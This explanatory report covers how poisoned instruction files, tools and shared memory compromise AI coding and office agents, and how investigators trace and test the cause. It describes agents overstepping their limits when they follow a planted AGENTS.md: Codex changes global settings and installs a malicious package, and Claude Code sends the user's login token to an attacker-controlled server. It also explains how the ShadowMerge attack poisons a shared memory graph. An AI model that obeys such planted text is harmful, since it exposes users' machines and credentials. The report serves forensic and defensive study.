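Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, describes a case that went in the other direction, from an agent's instructions to outside software. A coding agent on a customer's computer tried to install function-color, a package already known to be malicious, and Forever Security's monitoring software stopped it before any code ran.

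The instruction to install the package came from a file called AGENTS.md in the user's Downloads folder. Codex and several other coding agents look for a file with this name in the folder where they start, and treat its contents as instructions. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) reports that the agent had started its session in Downloads, and nobody knew how the file had got there.

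To test how such an attack could work from start to finish, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet of Forever Security then built a web page that saved an AGENTS.md file to the Downloads folder without asking the user. The test shows that a website could have planted the customer's file, but it doesn't prove that this is how the file got there.

The researchers also gave Codex the attacker's original file. When the user opened Codex in the folder containing the file and gave it any task, Codex first changed its own settings and then installed the package (Markovic, 2026, *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*). The attack worked in more than 90% of attempts. Most attempts used a harmless substitute that only opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package once, in an isolated virtual machine.

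The settings that Codex changed apply to the whole computer, so every later Codex session, in any project, would run the attacker's command. Deleting AGENTS.md would not undo the change or remove the package.

The planted file had poisoned the agent's standing instructions, but only for sessions in the Downloads folder. By following the file, the agent extended the poisoning to all its sessions and brought in malicious code. Under MITRE's definitions, function-color may be closer to a "malicious package" than to a poisoned tool, because the agent installs it without using it for a task. But coding agents also start local MCP servers by running a command from their settings. An attacker who can make an agent edit those settings could connect it to a poisoned tool in the same way.

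Weizman and Samet wrote a different file for Claude Code, which they found much harder to fool. In it, they asked the agent to make a small change to its settings, supposedly to use the company's internal gateway. The change sent Claude Code's requests, along with the user's login token, to a server an attacker could control. Claude Code made the change in about half the attempts. This version of the attack poisons no tools, so replacing tools would not stop the leak.

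Markovic notes that Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in trusted folders, and that Downloads becomes one once the user has worked there. OpenAI could presumably change that. Forever Security therefore seems to go too far in arguing that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as designed.

The number of people exposed is unclear. Forever Security says in one place that about half of its customers run a coding agent inside Downloads. Elsewhere it says that half of companies have employees who use such agents at all, which would be much less alarming. The company also sells monitoring for AI agents, as KIberblick points out, so it has a commercial interest in the threat.

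### From one agent to another

Some organisations let several users' agents share a memory, so what one agent saves can change how another agent treats a different user. In *ShadowMerge*, Luo, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that exploits this on Mem0's graph memory, which stores knowledge as a network of things and the relations between them. The attacker has an ordinary user account and cannot edit the memory directly.

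The attack has two parts:

G_P = Merge(G₀, P)

f(q, Retr(G_P, q)) = y⁻

The attacker sends a message, and the memory system merges its content into the shared graph, poisoning the graph. Later, when another user asks a question, the system retrieves the relevant part of the graph, and the model gives the answer the attacker wants.

In one example, the graph correctly records that nitric oxide is crucial for an effect of a diabetes drug. The attacker's message adds the opposite claim. The memory system attaches both claims to nitric oxide without resolving the contradiction. When a second user asks about the drug, the agent retrieves the false claim and gives the wrong answer.

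ShadowMerge succeeded in 93.8% of cases on average across medical questions, online shopping and tool use. The best earlier attack that Luo and colleagues tested had a success rate 50.3 percentage points lower, because many of its false claims never entered the graph in a usable form or were not retrieved for the right question. ShadowMerge had little effect on unrelated tasks, so routine use might not expose it. But the attacker has to guess in advance what another user will ask and choose a suitable false answer.

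The second user's tools and conversation are clean throughout. The graph is part of each agent's persistent state, so every agent that shares it is poisoned. Restoring the second user's private notes would not help, because the false claim is in the shared graph. Contradictory claims written by different users would be a useful clue.

Poison can also travel between agents that send each other messages. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* models this spread in a population with two classes of agent. Let a be the average number of other agents in the first class that one poisoned agent in that class goes on to poison, and let d be the same number for the second class. Let b and c be the average numbers poisoned from one class to the other, in each direction. If a and d are both below 1, neither class could sustain the spread alone. Together they can if

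bc > (1 − a)(1 − d)

The spread keeps growing if enough poison passes back and forth between the classes. In the paper's worked example, the number of newly poisoned agents grows by a factor of 1.092 each round, even though a and d are both below 1. Isolating the agents from outside content and limiting what they can store reduce the factor to 0.381, so the spread dies out. These figures come from assumed values, not measurements of real agents.

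### Entry point and present cause

Mixed incidents seem to be common when skilled attackers test real systems. Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, spent a year testing deployed agents. It often saw memory poisoning and prompt injection through outside content, and found that the two were "frequently combined". Outside content was the most reliable way in, and one successful injection was enough to affect later sessions. Microsoft gives no counts, and the findings show what its testers achieved rather than how often criminals do the same.

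When tool poisoning has led to agent poisoning, or the reverse, an incident report has to include both the compromise entry point and the present cause, which is the corrupted part found by applying the replacement criterion.

| Incident | Entry point | Present cause | What remains after the entry point is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The calendar tool's false line becomes a saved note | The calendar tool's result | The assistant's memory | The note and any later entries based on it |
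| A web page plants the instruction file in the Codex test | The web page | The instruction file, the changed settings and the package | All three |
| A user plants a false claim in a shared graph | That user's message | The shared memory | The false claim |

The present cause can change while the entry point stays the same. Before the assistant saves anything, the poisoned calendar tool is the only cause, and replacing it ends the harm. Once the note is in memory, the tool and the note can each cause the copies in a task that uses the calendar, so correcting only one of them isn't enough. After the supplier repairs the tool, only the note remains as a cause. An operator who runs the replacement test at each of these times could get three different correct answers, so the report should give the date of the test.

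Sometimes an investigator can identify the immediate cause but not how it got in. On the customer's computer, Forever Security could see that the agent got the instruction to install the package from the instruction file, but not where that file had come from. Deleting the file would make the next session in that folder safer, but it would not stop another copy from arriving the same way.

The entry point also shows who else may be at risk. If the office reports only "memory poisoning", it may delete the assistant's note without warning the calendar supplier's other customers. The assistant could then save the same note again, because the tool is still poisoned. If the office reports only "tool poisoning", it may disconnect the calendar and assume the copies will stop, even though the assistant still has the address in its notes.

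## Recording evidence and tracing a harmful action to its source

When the office discovers the stray copies, it should copy the evidence before deleting the suspicious note or disconnecting the calendar. Either change might stop the stray copies, but it would also alter the system that the investigator has to examine. Deleting a note can destroy the only record of when it arrived, and a tool server can replace a poisoned description with a clean one at the next connection.

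### What to save before changing anything

| What to save | What it helps to tell apart |
|---|---|
| Tool descriptions exactly as the servers sent them, with dates | A poisoned description and a clean one, or a rug pull and a description that was harmful from the start |
| The full planning context of each round | Text from a tool, from memory, from the standing instructions and from the user |
| The arguments the agent emitted | A bad decision by the model and bad execution by the tool |
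| The tool's actual effects, such as the mail provider's record of sent messages | The same two, since the comparison needs both records |
| Memory reads and writes, with the source of each entry | A note that reached the model and one that only sat in storage, and a note from a tool and one from a user |
| Instruction files, settings and their earlier versions | Altered instructions and a poisoned memory, or a hostile server and an edited list of servers |
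| The model's name, version and settings | A change in the model and a change in the text it read |

A copy of each tool's installed code belongs with these items, because a registry may delete a malicious version after someone reports it.

Memory entries are much more useful with a provenance label, which is kept with a piece of content and records where it came from. If the label on the note about the archive address identifies the calendar tool as the source, the office knows to examine the calendar as well as the memory.

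Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, rank the evidence in AI systems by how quickly it disappears. Data inside the processors that run the model disappears first, and hardly anyone can recover it. The assembled context is next, and it is usually lost when the request ends unless someone logged it. Ordinary logs last longer. Document stores and agent memory survive, but their contents keep changing. Weights and training data are the most stable. The office should collect whatever it can reach in that order.

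Much of this evidence will exist only if someone arranged to record it. MCP has no built-in audit trail, according to *MCP-38* (2026), so tool calls and changes to memory may leave no record. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, part of an open standard for software monitoring, makes recording the model's system instructions optional, so a company can follow the standard and still have no copy of them.

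Records of a call and its effect can also be hard to match. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026), a practitioners' account from the financial industry, found that calls to tools built without auditing in mind carried no case or session identifier. The developers had to change every tool's interface to add one. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) gives an example of a better log entry, which links a tool call to the session, the step in the agent's plan, the model version and the permission that allowed it.

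An agent's own account of its actions is a poor substitute for recorded evidence. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) warns that agents can omit, rename or misdescribe the tools they called, so it relies on the messages between client and server instead. Even a detailed transcript may be unreliable if the agent can edit it. In *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), all three command-line agents tested accepted a forged transcript entry as a user message when they resumed a session. Keeping an independent log where the agent's tools cannot write avoids this problem.

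### Comparing the call with what the tool did

After saving the evidence, the investigator picks one message that reached the unknown address and finds the mail call that produced it. The first step is to compare the recipients in that call with those in the mail provider's log. The tool's own confirmation is not reliable here, because a malicious tool can return a false one.

If the address appears in the sent mail but not in the call, the investigator should suspect the mail tool's code. The investigator should also check the mail account for a forwarding rule, which could send copies independently of the tool.

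If the address is in the call, the model put it there, and the next step is to search the planning context for the text that supplied it. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, define such a search exactly:

H(s, a) = {ℓ(e) : e ∈ E₍<a₎, s occurs in e}

Here s is the value in question, such as the address, and a is the harmful action. E₍<a₎ is the set of outside records the agent had before that action, and ℓ(e) is the location of record e. H lists every earlier record that contains the address. The mail tool's confirmation may repeat the address, but it came after the call, so it cannot be the source. Yun and colleagues search the user's own request separately.

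| Where the address first appears | What to examine |
|---|---|
| The user's request | Whether the user really sent that message |
| A tool description | The server that supplied the description |
| An earlier tool result | The tool, and any outside page or document it fetched |
| A recalled note | The memory, and whatever wrote the note |
| Standing instructions | The instruction and configuration files |
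| Nowhere | Missing parts of the context, an address built up from several pieces, or the model's weights |

The address may appear in several places, and finding it in one of them does not prove that the text there caused the action. An investigation can also miss the real cause. *The Misattribution Gap* (2026) reports that methods relying on session logs failed to identify poisoned memory as the cause.

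Some effects of a tool call happen long after the call and outside the agent's own software. In an example from *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a malicious request leads an agent to add a job to the computer's scheduler. An hour later, the scheduler starts a program that connects to the attacker. The agent's log includes the job's creation but not the connection.

The tool AgentLoupe numbers each exchange with the model and, inside the operating system, attaches that number to the files, programs and connections that result. Any program that later opens such a file inherits the number. In one test, a session wrote a harmful instruction into an AGENTS.md file, a later session followed it, and the number on the file linked the two sessions.

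AgentLoupe slowed three ordinary tasks by 4.5% to 8.0%. Bao and colleagues tried it on only two attacks and have not measured how often it makes a false link or misses a real one. It also covers only the computer it runs on, so it could not reveal what a remote mail server did with a message.

### Tracing actions backwards in OpenClaw

In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined which of these records OpenClaw, a widely used agent, leaves behind. They installed it on a virtual machine, carried out one action at a time and saved a copy of the disk after each. They then compared successive copies to see which files each action had changed, and studied OpenClaw's source code to learn what the files meant.

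The session transcript is the richest source of evidence. It contains the user's messages, the model's replies and every tool call, with an identifier linking each call to its result. The investigator starts at the harmful call and works back through the session, looking for what prompted each step. The origin could be a user's message, a memory entry, a scheduled job or the agent's own earlier reasoning.

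For an office assistant that ran on OpenClaw, an investigator might trace the mail call to a recalled note. The investigator would then look for the session in which the agent wrote the note. That session might include a calendar result with the same address.

Two parts of the transcript need careful reading. When OpenClaw hands work to a subagent, a temporary helper, the subagent's transcript labels the main agent's instruction as a user message. The transcript may also include the model's reasoning, but OpenClaw can save only what the model's provider returns. For many leading models this is a summary, which may leave out what shaped the decision.

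The largest gap is the planning context, because OpenClaw does not permanently store the exact context given to the model. An index file sometimes lists the memory and instruction files that went into the prompt, along with the names of the available tools. But this list may describe only the latest state, and it never includes the full tool descriptions. A poisoned description of a calendar tool could therefore change the agent's behaviour without leaving its text on the disk.

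An investigator can rebuild part of the context from other files. When the agent reads or edits a memory file with its tools, the transcript records the text involved, which can reveal earlier versions of the file. The transcript does not record changes that a person or another program made directly. Backup copies of the configuration show older settings, and the transcript marks the points where OpenClaw compacted the conversation.

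The investigator also has to look in more than one place for a poisoned memory. In the February 2026 version that Gruber and Hilgert studied, the software put the main memory file into the system prompt. The agent also had instructions to read the two latest daily notes at the start of a session. A search of only the memory tool's calls would miss the main memory file.

OpenClaw's separate runtime logs sometimes list the tools available during a run. But the program deletes logs more than 24 hours old at startup, so restarting the assistant before copying the logs could destroy evidence. If a tool call appears in the logs but not in the transcript, someone may have tampered with the transcript. Deleting a session in the normal way only renames its transcript, so investigators can still read it.

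Repeating a request may not reproduce the incident. When Gruber and Hilgert asked for a reminder under the same conditions, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of regular tasks. Their study covers one agent on one operating system and examines only files on disk. Network records or a copy of the computer's working memory might fill some of the gaps.

### Finding the entry point in an application's code

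A transcript may show that an agent consulted its knowledge base without showing which part of the program let the harmful text in. In *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents*, Cai, Kim and Liu (2026) describe Origin, a tool they built to find that part. They define the compromise entry point as the call in the application's code whose return value first contained the malicious data. Origin reports the call's name, file and line number.

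Their main example is GPT-Researcher, a program that writes research reports from web pages and the user's own documents. A user complained that one report contained false information, although other reports were correct. The model might have invented the information, or someone might have manipulated a web page or poisoned the knowledge base.

The log recorded the research plan and the pages visited, which was enough for the analyst to identify the knowledge base as the source. It did not record individual function calls, and the source code contained 1,895 calls that could have brought in untrusted content. The analyst matched lines in the log to the code that printed them to exclude parts of the program that had not run, but 1,518 calls remained. Checking them by hand would have taken hours.

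Origin narrows the search in five steps:

1. It works out where the value returned by each call could travel through the program.
2. Developers label the functions that deal directly with outside sources, such as web pages, or inside sources, such as memory. In the applications tested, 2.4% to 8.9% of functions needed a label.
3. Rules use these labels to sort the functions by their job: receiving input, planning and acting, recalling stored information or assembling the prompt.
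4. The analyst asks a broad question, such as whether recalled information can reach the prompt and then affect an action. Origin returns only the functions on such paths.
5. The analyst picks a likely start and end from that smaller set, and Origin lists the possible paths between them.

For GPT-Researcher, the broad question returned 135 functions, eight of which recalled stored information. The user kept the knowledge base on a local disk, so the analyst chose the function that loads local documents as the starting point. The endpoint was the function that writes the finished report as a PDF. Origin found four paths between these two functions, and the entry point was the call that reads a document from the disk.

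Tracing harm from a poisoned memory takes two rounds. In Quivr, a chat assistant, the first round traced false information from the stored chat history to the assistant's answer. The second traced an incoming message into the same history. The entry point was therefore the call that received the attacker's message, which ran in an earlier session than the one where the harm occurred.

Cai and colleagues investigated eight incidents in five applications: GPT-Researcher, Quivr, aider, MetaGPT and SWE-agent. In every incident, they narrowed the candidates to a single entry point, and it was the correct one. The broad questions removed 64% to 94% of the program variables from consideration. The researchers also tested three existing code analysis tools. Even when given the correct start and end, two failed in all eight incidents, and the third succeeded in one.

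The researchers carried out these investigations themselves, so the perfect score does not show how well outside analysts would do. Origin identifies a place in the code, which may not be enough to repair the damage. To name the poisoned document, the analyst needs a log of which document the call was set to load. Without that log, Origin at least shows the developers where to add one.

More seriously, Origin is for applications with predefined workflows, in which the program's code decides the order of the steps. In OpenClaw or the office assistant, the model chooses the next tool while it works, so the code alone is not enough to identify which tool brought in the malicious data. Origin still worked on SWE-agent, which contains a loop of this kind, because the entry point and the harmful effect were both outside that loop. Cai and colleagues also leave out attacks through the software supply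 chain, such as a mail tool with malicious code.

### Asking about one part of an action

For an agent that chooses its own tools, the investigator has to rely more on the session history. A single action can have several sources. In the false compliance address case, a saved note prompted the copy, but the address came from the poisoned address-book tool. An investigator who asks only which earlier step mattered most may find one source and miss the other.

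Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, therefore make the investigator's question part of the task:

(H, a*, q) → (S_q, E_q)

H now stands for the session's history, a* for the action and q for the question. S_q is the source, the step where the relevant information or rule first appears. E_q is the sequence of later steps that carried it to the action.

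Their method does not need access to the model that acted. It first describes an alternative action without the part in question, for example going ahead without committing to that recipient. A small open model then reads the history, and the software measures how strongly each word affects this model's preference for the real action over the alternative. Words related to the question get extra weight:

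wᵢ = aᵢ × exp(Rᵢ / τ)

For word i, aᵢ is its effect on the preference, Rᵢ is its similarity to the question, and τ controls how much that similarity counts. The software combines the word scores into a score for each step in the history. Three small models each rank the steps this way. If they agree on the top step, that step is the answer. Otherwise, a language model chooses from the steps they ranked highest.

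Liu and colleagues wrote a benchmark of 1,396 questions about simulated agent sessions. The questions ask which policy an action rested on, where one of its arguments came from, how an earlier failure spread, or what led to unsafe behaviour. On the 1,041 questions kept for the final test, the method found the correct source 64.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the larger models they compared it with, scored 60.4%, though newer models might do better.

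The method is wrong more than a third of the time, so it can help investigators decide where to look first but is too unreliable to confirm the source. It recovered the exact sequence of intermediate steps for only 29.8% of questions. Each question in the benchmark has one correct source, so the results provide little evidence about cases where a note and a tool supply the same address. Liu and colleagues also note that their method finds evidence in the visible history and does not establish what caused the model to act.

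### Correct answers without evidence

An investigator might give the log to a language model and ask where the address came from. Yun and colleagues found that models can answer such questions correctly even when the log they are given does not support the answer.

They used 64 actions by agents in a simulated bank. The agents had instructions to cite the inputs behind each action by short identifiers. In one case, an agent read a bill, paid the account named on it and cited "in-3". The bill and the payment were both in the evidence, but the researchers withheld the table showing that "in-3" meant the bill. The correct set of cited sources is

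J(s, a) = H(s, a) ∩ {m(b) : b ∈ Bₐ}

Bₐ is the set of identifiers the agent cited for action a, and m is the table that matches each identifier to a record. J therefore contains the cited records that include the value. In 28 of the 64 cases, J was impossible to determine without the table, and the correct response was to say so.

| The 28 cases that needed the table | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
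|---|---|---|
| Without it: made an unsupported claim | 26 | 21 |
| Unsupported claims that matched the full record | 22 | 12 |
| With it: gave a correct, supported answer | 24 | 21 |

A test that checked only final answers would have given Sonnet credit for 22 guesses. Asking a second model would not have solved the problem, because in 11 cases both models made the same correct but unsupported claim. A simple program that searched for the exact text and looked up identifiers in the table was right in all 64 cases. Without the table, it reported that the evidence was insufficient whenever that was true.

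The researchers removed the tables deliberately, so the study does not show how often real logs lack them. Still, the results are a good reason for the office to save identifiers with the records they refer to, and to search for the stray address with ordinary software before asking a model to interpret the log. Even a well-supported citation may not identify what influenced the agent.

### What access to the model adds

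What an investigator can conclude also depends on which parts of the system are within reach. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels of access.

| Access | Typical investigator | What the investigator can establish |
|---|---|---|
| White box: weights, training data and logs | The model's supplier | Whether the weights differ from a trusted copy, and whether the training data contains likely causes |
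| Grey box: logs, prompts, memory and settings | The company that runs the agent | What the agent called, which text it had read and how that text probably arrived |
| Black box: inputs and outputs only | An outside regulator | That harmful behaviour occurs, and under what conditions |

The office has grey-box access, so it can compare the mail call with the sent message and trace the address to a note or a description without seeing the model's weights. If the context is complete and the address isn't in it, the office has reason to suspect the weights but cannot confirm this on its own.

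A supplier with the training data can also search it for the examples behind a harmful output. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeTracer, which starts from unsafe code that a model has suggested. A language model describes the unsafe logic, and the software retrieves similar examples from the data used for the model's further training. The language model then judges whether each example contains the same logic. In most of the tests, CodeTracer had to find 20 poisoned examples among 80,000 clean ones, and it was highly accurate. However, it assumes that a backdoor caused the unsafe suggestion, and its tests cover code completion rather than agents that use tools.

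Dehghantanha and Homayoun caution that white-box methods often provide indications rather than proof, especially for large models. They also stress that the model may have changed since the incident. A supplier can update a hosted model without telling its customers, so an investigator might test a different model from the one that did the harm. They call for a verifiable, dated record that links each output to the exact model version, settings and stored documents behind it, but there is no standard way to produce one yet. Until there is, the office can save the version name the supplier reported but cannot verify it.

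Lack of access to a tool limits an investigation in the same way. If the mail tool runs on someone else's server, the office can show that the unknown address was missing from the call and present in the sent message, but it cannot tell whether the tool's operator or an intruder added it. Access to the model would not help, because the address never passed through the model.

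## Testing which component causes the harm

Suppose the office finds the stray address in its assistant's mail calls, which rules out the mail tool's code as the source of those copies. The address also appears in a note that the assistant recalled before each call, and the note's provenance label lists the calendar tool as its origin. The cause could be the note, the calendar tool, or both together. To find out, the office needs a removal test, in which an investigator removes one component, or replaces it with a clean one, and reruns the task to see whether the harm stops.

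### Why reading the log is not enough

In *The Misattribution Gap*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) imagine a company whose agents write reports for its board. The reports start to include customers' identification numbers, which the company's rules forbid. The company blames the model and retrains it, but the numbers come back in a later report. The real cause is a false policy document that someone uploaded to the agents' shared memory three months earlier.

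The researchers then built such a system, in which one agent looked up data policies, another summarised them and a third wrote the report. All three read from a shared store of 90 genuine documents and wrote their outputs back to it, so the store was part of their persistent state. The researchers added false policies that called for customer, account or patient identifiers in reports. Of the 70 they tried, 65 got past two safety classifiers and made the agents include forbidden identifiers more often. ServiceNow had trained one of the classifiers to detect memory poisoning.

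Ahad and colleagues ran three methods on 64 of the harmful cases to find the cause of the agent's failure. The methods come from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), and each uses a language model to read the log without rerunning anything.

| Method | How the model reads the log | Verdict in the 64 cases |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | The whole log in one go | Memory in 32, the model in 32 |
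| Binary search | By choosing, again and again, the half that contains the error | The model in all 64 |
| Step by step | One step at a time | Undecided in all 64 |

Memory was the true cause every time, so binary search was always wrong and reading the whole log at once was no better than a coin toss. Ahad and colleagues expect that a company that got any of these results would retrain its model and leave the false document in place.

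The comparison is unfair to the methods, which were designed to identify which agent in a group made the decisive mistake and at which step, not to choose between a model and its memory. The test also had no cases in which the model was at fault, so a method that always answered "memory" would have scored 100%.

Newer models are better at diagnosing failures from logs, but they are still far from reliable. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) gave 13 current models the logs of 62 failed tasks from a simulated online shop. For each log, the model had to choose one step and replace the agent's action with a better one. The software restored the shop to its state before that step, applied the new action and let the original agent continue from there five times. As a control, it did the same with the agent's original action.

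The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the agent's success rate by 51.3 percentage points over this control, but there were five failures that no model could repair. The failures were accidental mistakes in a system without long-term memory. A false policy that reads like a real one may well be harder to spot than these mistakes.

### What the indistinguishability theorem covers

Ahad and colleagues present a theorem to show that the misdiagnosis is unavoidable. According to the theorem, for any sequence of session logs from an agent with a poisoned memory, a misaligned agent with a clean memory could produce an identical sequence. "Misaligned" here means that the model itself tends to do the harmful thing. If the theorem is right, no audit of the model can tell the two agents apart. The proof has four steps:

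1. Take the logs of a system whose memory contains the false document m*.
2. Imagine another system with harmless filler in place of m*, such that the agents retrieve the filler just as often.
3. Alter the model in that system until it includes the forbidden identifier as often as the poisoned system did.
4. The two systems now give the same outputs at the same rate, and the classifiers raise no alarm in either, so the logs look the same.

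The last step doesn't follow from the paper's definitions. Its logs include the documents the agents retrieved, so one log contains a false policy and the other contains filler. Ahad and colleagues treat this difference as invisible because m* reads like ordinary policy. A classifier may miss it, but a compliance officer could compare m* with the company's real policies.

The second step also has a gap. The proof gives the filler the same embedding norm as m*, meaning that the vectors representing the two texts have the same length. But similarity search depends largely on a vector's direction, so equal length does not ensure that the agents retrieve both texts equally often.

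The two systems also differ in the agents' reasoning. With 59 of the 65 effective documents, the main model, gpt-oss-20b, cited the false policy in its reasoning before following it. A misaligned agent with a clean memory would have no such policy to cite. The theorem is therefore convincing only for an auditor who sees the outputs and the alarms but not the retrieved text or the reasoning.

It is unclear how often reasoning would help in practice. The five models in the study had only 7 to 20 billion parameters, and the figure of 59 comes from just one of them, gpt-oss-20b, whose full reasoning the researchers could read. A larger model might question a strange policy or follow it without comment, as gpt-oss-20b did with the other six documents.

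Even a complete log cannot prove what caused an action. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) point out in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a transcript doesn't separate a cause from something that merely occurs alongside it. For example, gpt-oss-20b put the forbidden identifier in its reports just as often without five of Ahad and colleagues' 70 documents as with them, so those five had no effect. Anyone who read only the logs from the poisoned runs would have seen a false policy followed by a violation, and would probably have blamed the policy.

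An experiment can distinguish the two systems in the theorem. If the investigator gives both agents a clean memory, the poisoned agent stops misbehaving and the misaligned one continues.

### Clearing the conversation and keeping the memory

A test of memory has to exclude the current conversation, which may contain the same harmful text. Xu and colleagues do this with an isolation procedure in their MemFlow tests of stored preferences:

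1. Write the harmful preference to memory M, which gives the poisoned memory M′.
2. Before each test task, set the conversation history H to empty (H = ∅) and leave M′ as it is.
3. Retrieve the memories relevant to the task from M′ and run the agent.
4. Check the tool calls for a breach of the safety rules. Any breach counts as an effect of memory.

The conclusion in the last step depends on Xu and colleagues' stated assumption that the tools and the system prompt are trustworthy. In the office, that assumption is in doubt. A false rule in the calendar's description would return with every new session, and anyone following the isolation procedure would wrongly attribute the copies to memory. The office therefore also has to vary the tool.

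### The two-by-two test

In a two-by-two test, the investigator runs the same task under four conditions. The tool is either the suspect one or a clean replacement that does the same job, and the agent has either its current persistent state or a clean snapshot. The replacement criterion already compares most of these conditions, but the two-by-two test adds repeated runs and a condition in which both the tool and the agent's state are clean.

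The office could carry it out as follows:

1. Copy the assistant to a test system where outgoing mail goes to a dummy mail server, so that the test leaks nothing.
2. Choose a request that led to a stray copy in real use.
3. Before every run, restore the snapshot for that condition, connect the right version of the tool and start a new session.
4. Send the request, and look for the stray address in the dummy server's records, not in the assistant's own account of what it did.
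5. Run each condition 20 times, in mixed order, in case a supplier changes the model or the tool during the test.

The investigator needs to restore the snapshot before every run because a run can change the memory. If the calendar is still poisoned and the memory starts clean, the assistant might save the calendar's false line as a note during the first run. Without a restore, the second run would then start with a poisoned memory despite being labelled "clean state".

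A snapshot can also be incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with a benchmark whose tools fail at random. They replaced the language model with a fixed program to eliminate variation from the model. They saved 24 states, restored each one five times and compared the restored runs with the original. The restored runs always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

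The snapshots had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail. Once the researchers saved and restored that too, all 24 states matched the original. They would have missed the problem if they had compared the restored copies only with each other. The task's final result was the same in every case, so the mismatch might not matter to an office that only counts stray copies. But the mismatch is still a good reason to begin with an unedited control, in which the investigator restores the current state, changes nothing and checks that the harm appears about as often as in real use. If it doesn't, the investigator can learn little from the other three conditions.

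The table shows four results the office might get, using invented counts. Each count is the number of runs, out of 20, in which the assistant sent a stray copy.

| Calendar tool | Persistent state | Tool fault | State fault | Needs both | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect | Current | 18 | 18 | 17 | 19 |
| Replaced | Current | 0 | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| Suspect | Clean | 17 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
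| Replaced | Clean | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The copies depend only on the calendar if the fault is in the tool, and only on the memory if the fault is in the state. The false compliance address would fit the "needs both" pattern, because it required both a saved note and a poisoned address book. The "either is enough" pattern would fit an assistant that had saved the calendar's false line while the calendar was still returning it.

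One number summarises how the tool and the state combine:

I = p₁₁ − p₀₁ − p₁₀ + p₀₀

Each p is the share of harmful runs in one condition. The first digit is 1 if the suspect tool is connected, and the second is 1 if the assistant has its current state. For the tool fault, I = 0.90 − 0 − 0.85 + 0 = 0.05, and the state fault gives the same value. With 20 runs per condition, a value this close to zero could easily be due to chance, so the tool and the state probably act separately. I is 0.85 when the harm needs both the tool and the state. It is −0.70 when either is enough, because removing one cause makes little difference while the other remains.

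Small differences between conditions mean little in a test of this size. A count of 18 out of 20 is consistent with a true rate from about 70% to 97%, and 17 out of 20 with one from about 64% to 95%. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) points out that hosted models also give varying answers to the same input, even at the setting that should make them most predictable, so it reports a range for every effect instead of relying on one rerun. A model on the office's own computer may instead repeat itself exactly if it runs with a fixed random seed, in which case 20 identical runs count as only one observation.

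When the harm needs two causes, removing either one stops it, so testing them separately makes each seem fully responsible, and the two measured effects add up to about twice the total. Shah divides the responsibility with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages the effect of each cause over every combination of the others. In a simulated failure that needed two wrong steps, the method assigned them 0.44 and 0.45, out of a total effect of about 0.91. An office that only wants to stop the leak can skip this calculation and correct both causes.

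If several tools are suspect, the investigator can replace them all at once and test them one by one only if the copies stop. A remote tool is harder to test because its operator may return clean results during the test or may have repaired the tool since the incident. The office can instead build a stand-in that returns the tool's saved description and results from the day of the harm, but the stand-in can answer only the calls recorded in the log.

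Suppose the office gets the invented counts for a state fault: 18, 17, 0 and 0. Something in the assistant's persistent state is causing the copies, not the calendar as it behaves now. The cause could be the memory or the configuration, and the office can test which by restoring only the memory. If the copies then stop in all 20 runs, the fault is in the memory.

### Swapping the model

A snapshot normally contains the memory and configuration files but not the model's weights, so all four conditions use the same model. If the copies had continued with a clean calendar and state, the office would have had reason to suspect the weights, although a hostile web page or another tool could produce the same result. Swapping the model, an intervention Shah describes, helps to show whether the weights are responsible.

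The best replacement is a trusted copy of the same model version. Using a different model can give a misleading result, because models differ in how readily they follow a harmful memory. When Xu and colleagues tested ranking the developer's rules above stored preferences, Gemini 2.5 Flash still chose the risky tool in 63.9% of cases on LangChain, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in only 2.8%. An investigator who replaced Gemini with Claude would have seen the harm almost disappear and might have concluded that Gemini's weights were poisoned, even though the memory caused the harm.

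The software around the model also affects the result. When Xu and colleagues ran the same test on LlamaIndex, Claude's rate was 58.3%. An investigator should therefore change only the model. *MemSecBench* (2026) applies the same rule when it reruns each case with a different memory system, keeping the agent software, the model and the memory's starting content the same.

The swap is easiest to interpret with clean tools and a clean state that still includes some harmless notes. Otherwise, one model might obey poisoned text that the other ignores. If the harm stops with the trusted copy and returns with the original weights, the weights are the cause. The office cannot run this test on a hosted model because only the supplier can replace its weights.

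### Removing memories one at a time

The office now knows that the fault is in the assistant's memory, but not which note to delete. Ahad and colleagues call their method for this Counterfactual Composition Testing:

1. Run the task several times with the full memory. If most runs are harmless, stop, because there is no stable harm to explain.
2. Sort the memory entries by how often the agents retrieve them.
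3. Remove the first entry and run the task several times again.
4. If most runs are now harmless, name that entry as the cause. Otherwise put it back and try the next one.

The researchers used three runs per step. They tested the method on 25 attacks, which they built from eight false documents and three models. The harm reappeared in 24 of them, and the method found the false document in 21 of those. A rival method that examines the content of documents found none, because the false policies looked genuine.

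In the three failures, gpt-oss-20b continued to include patient identifiers after the false document was gone. Ahad and colleagues attribute this to medical vocabulary that had built up in the agents' earlier outputs, and they regard it as a property of the model rather than a weakness of the method. The result would still be useful to a hospital with this problem because it would show that deleting the document was not enough.

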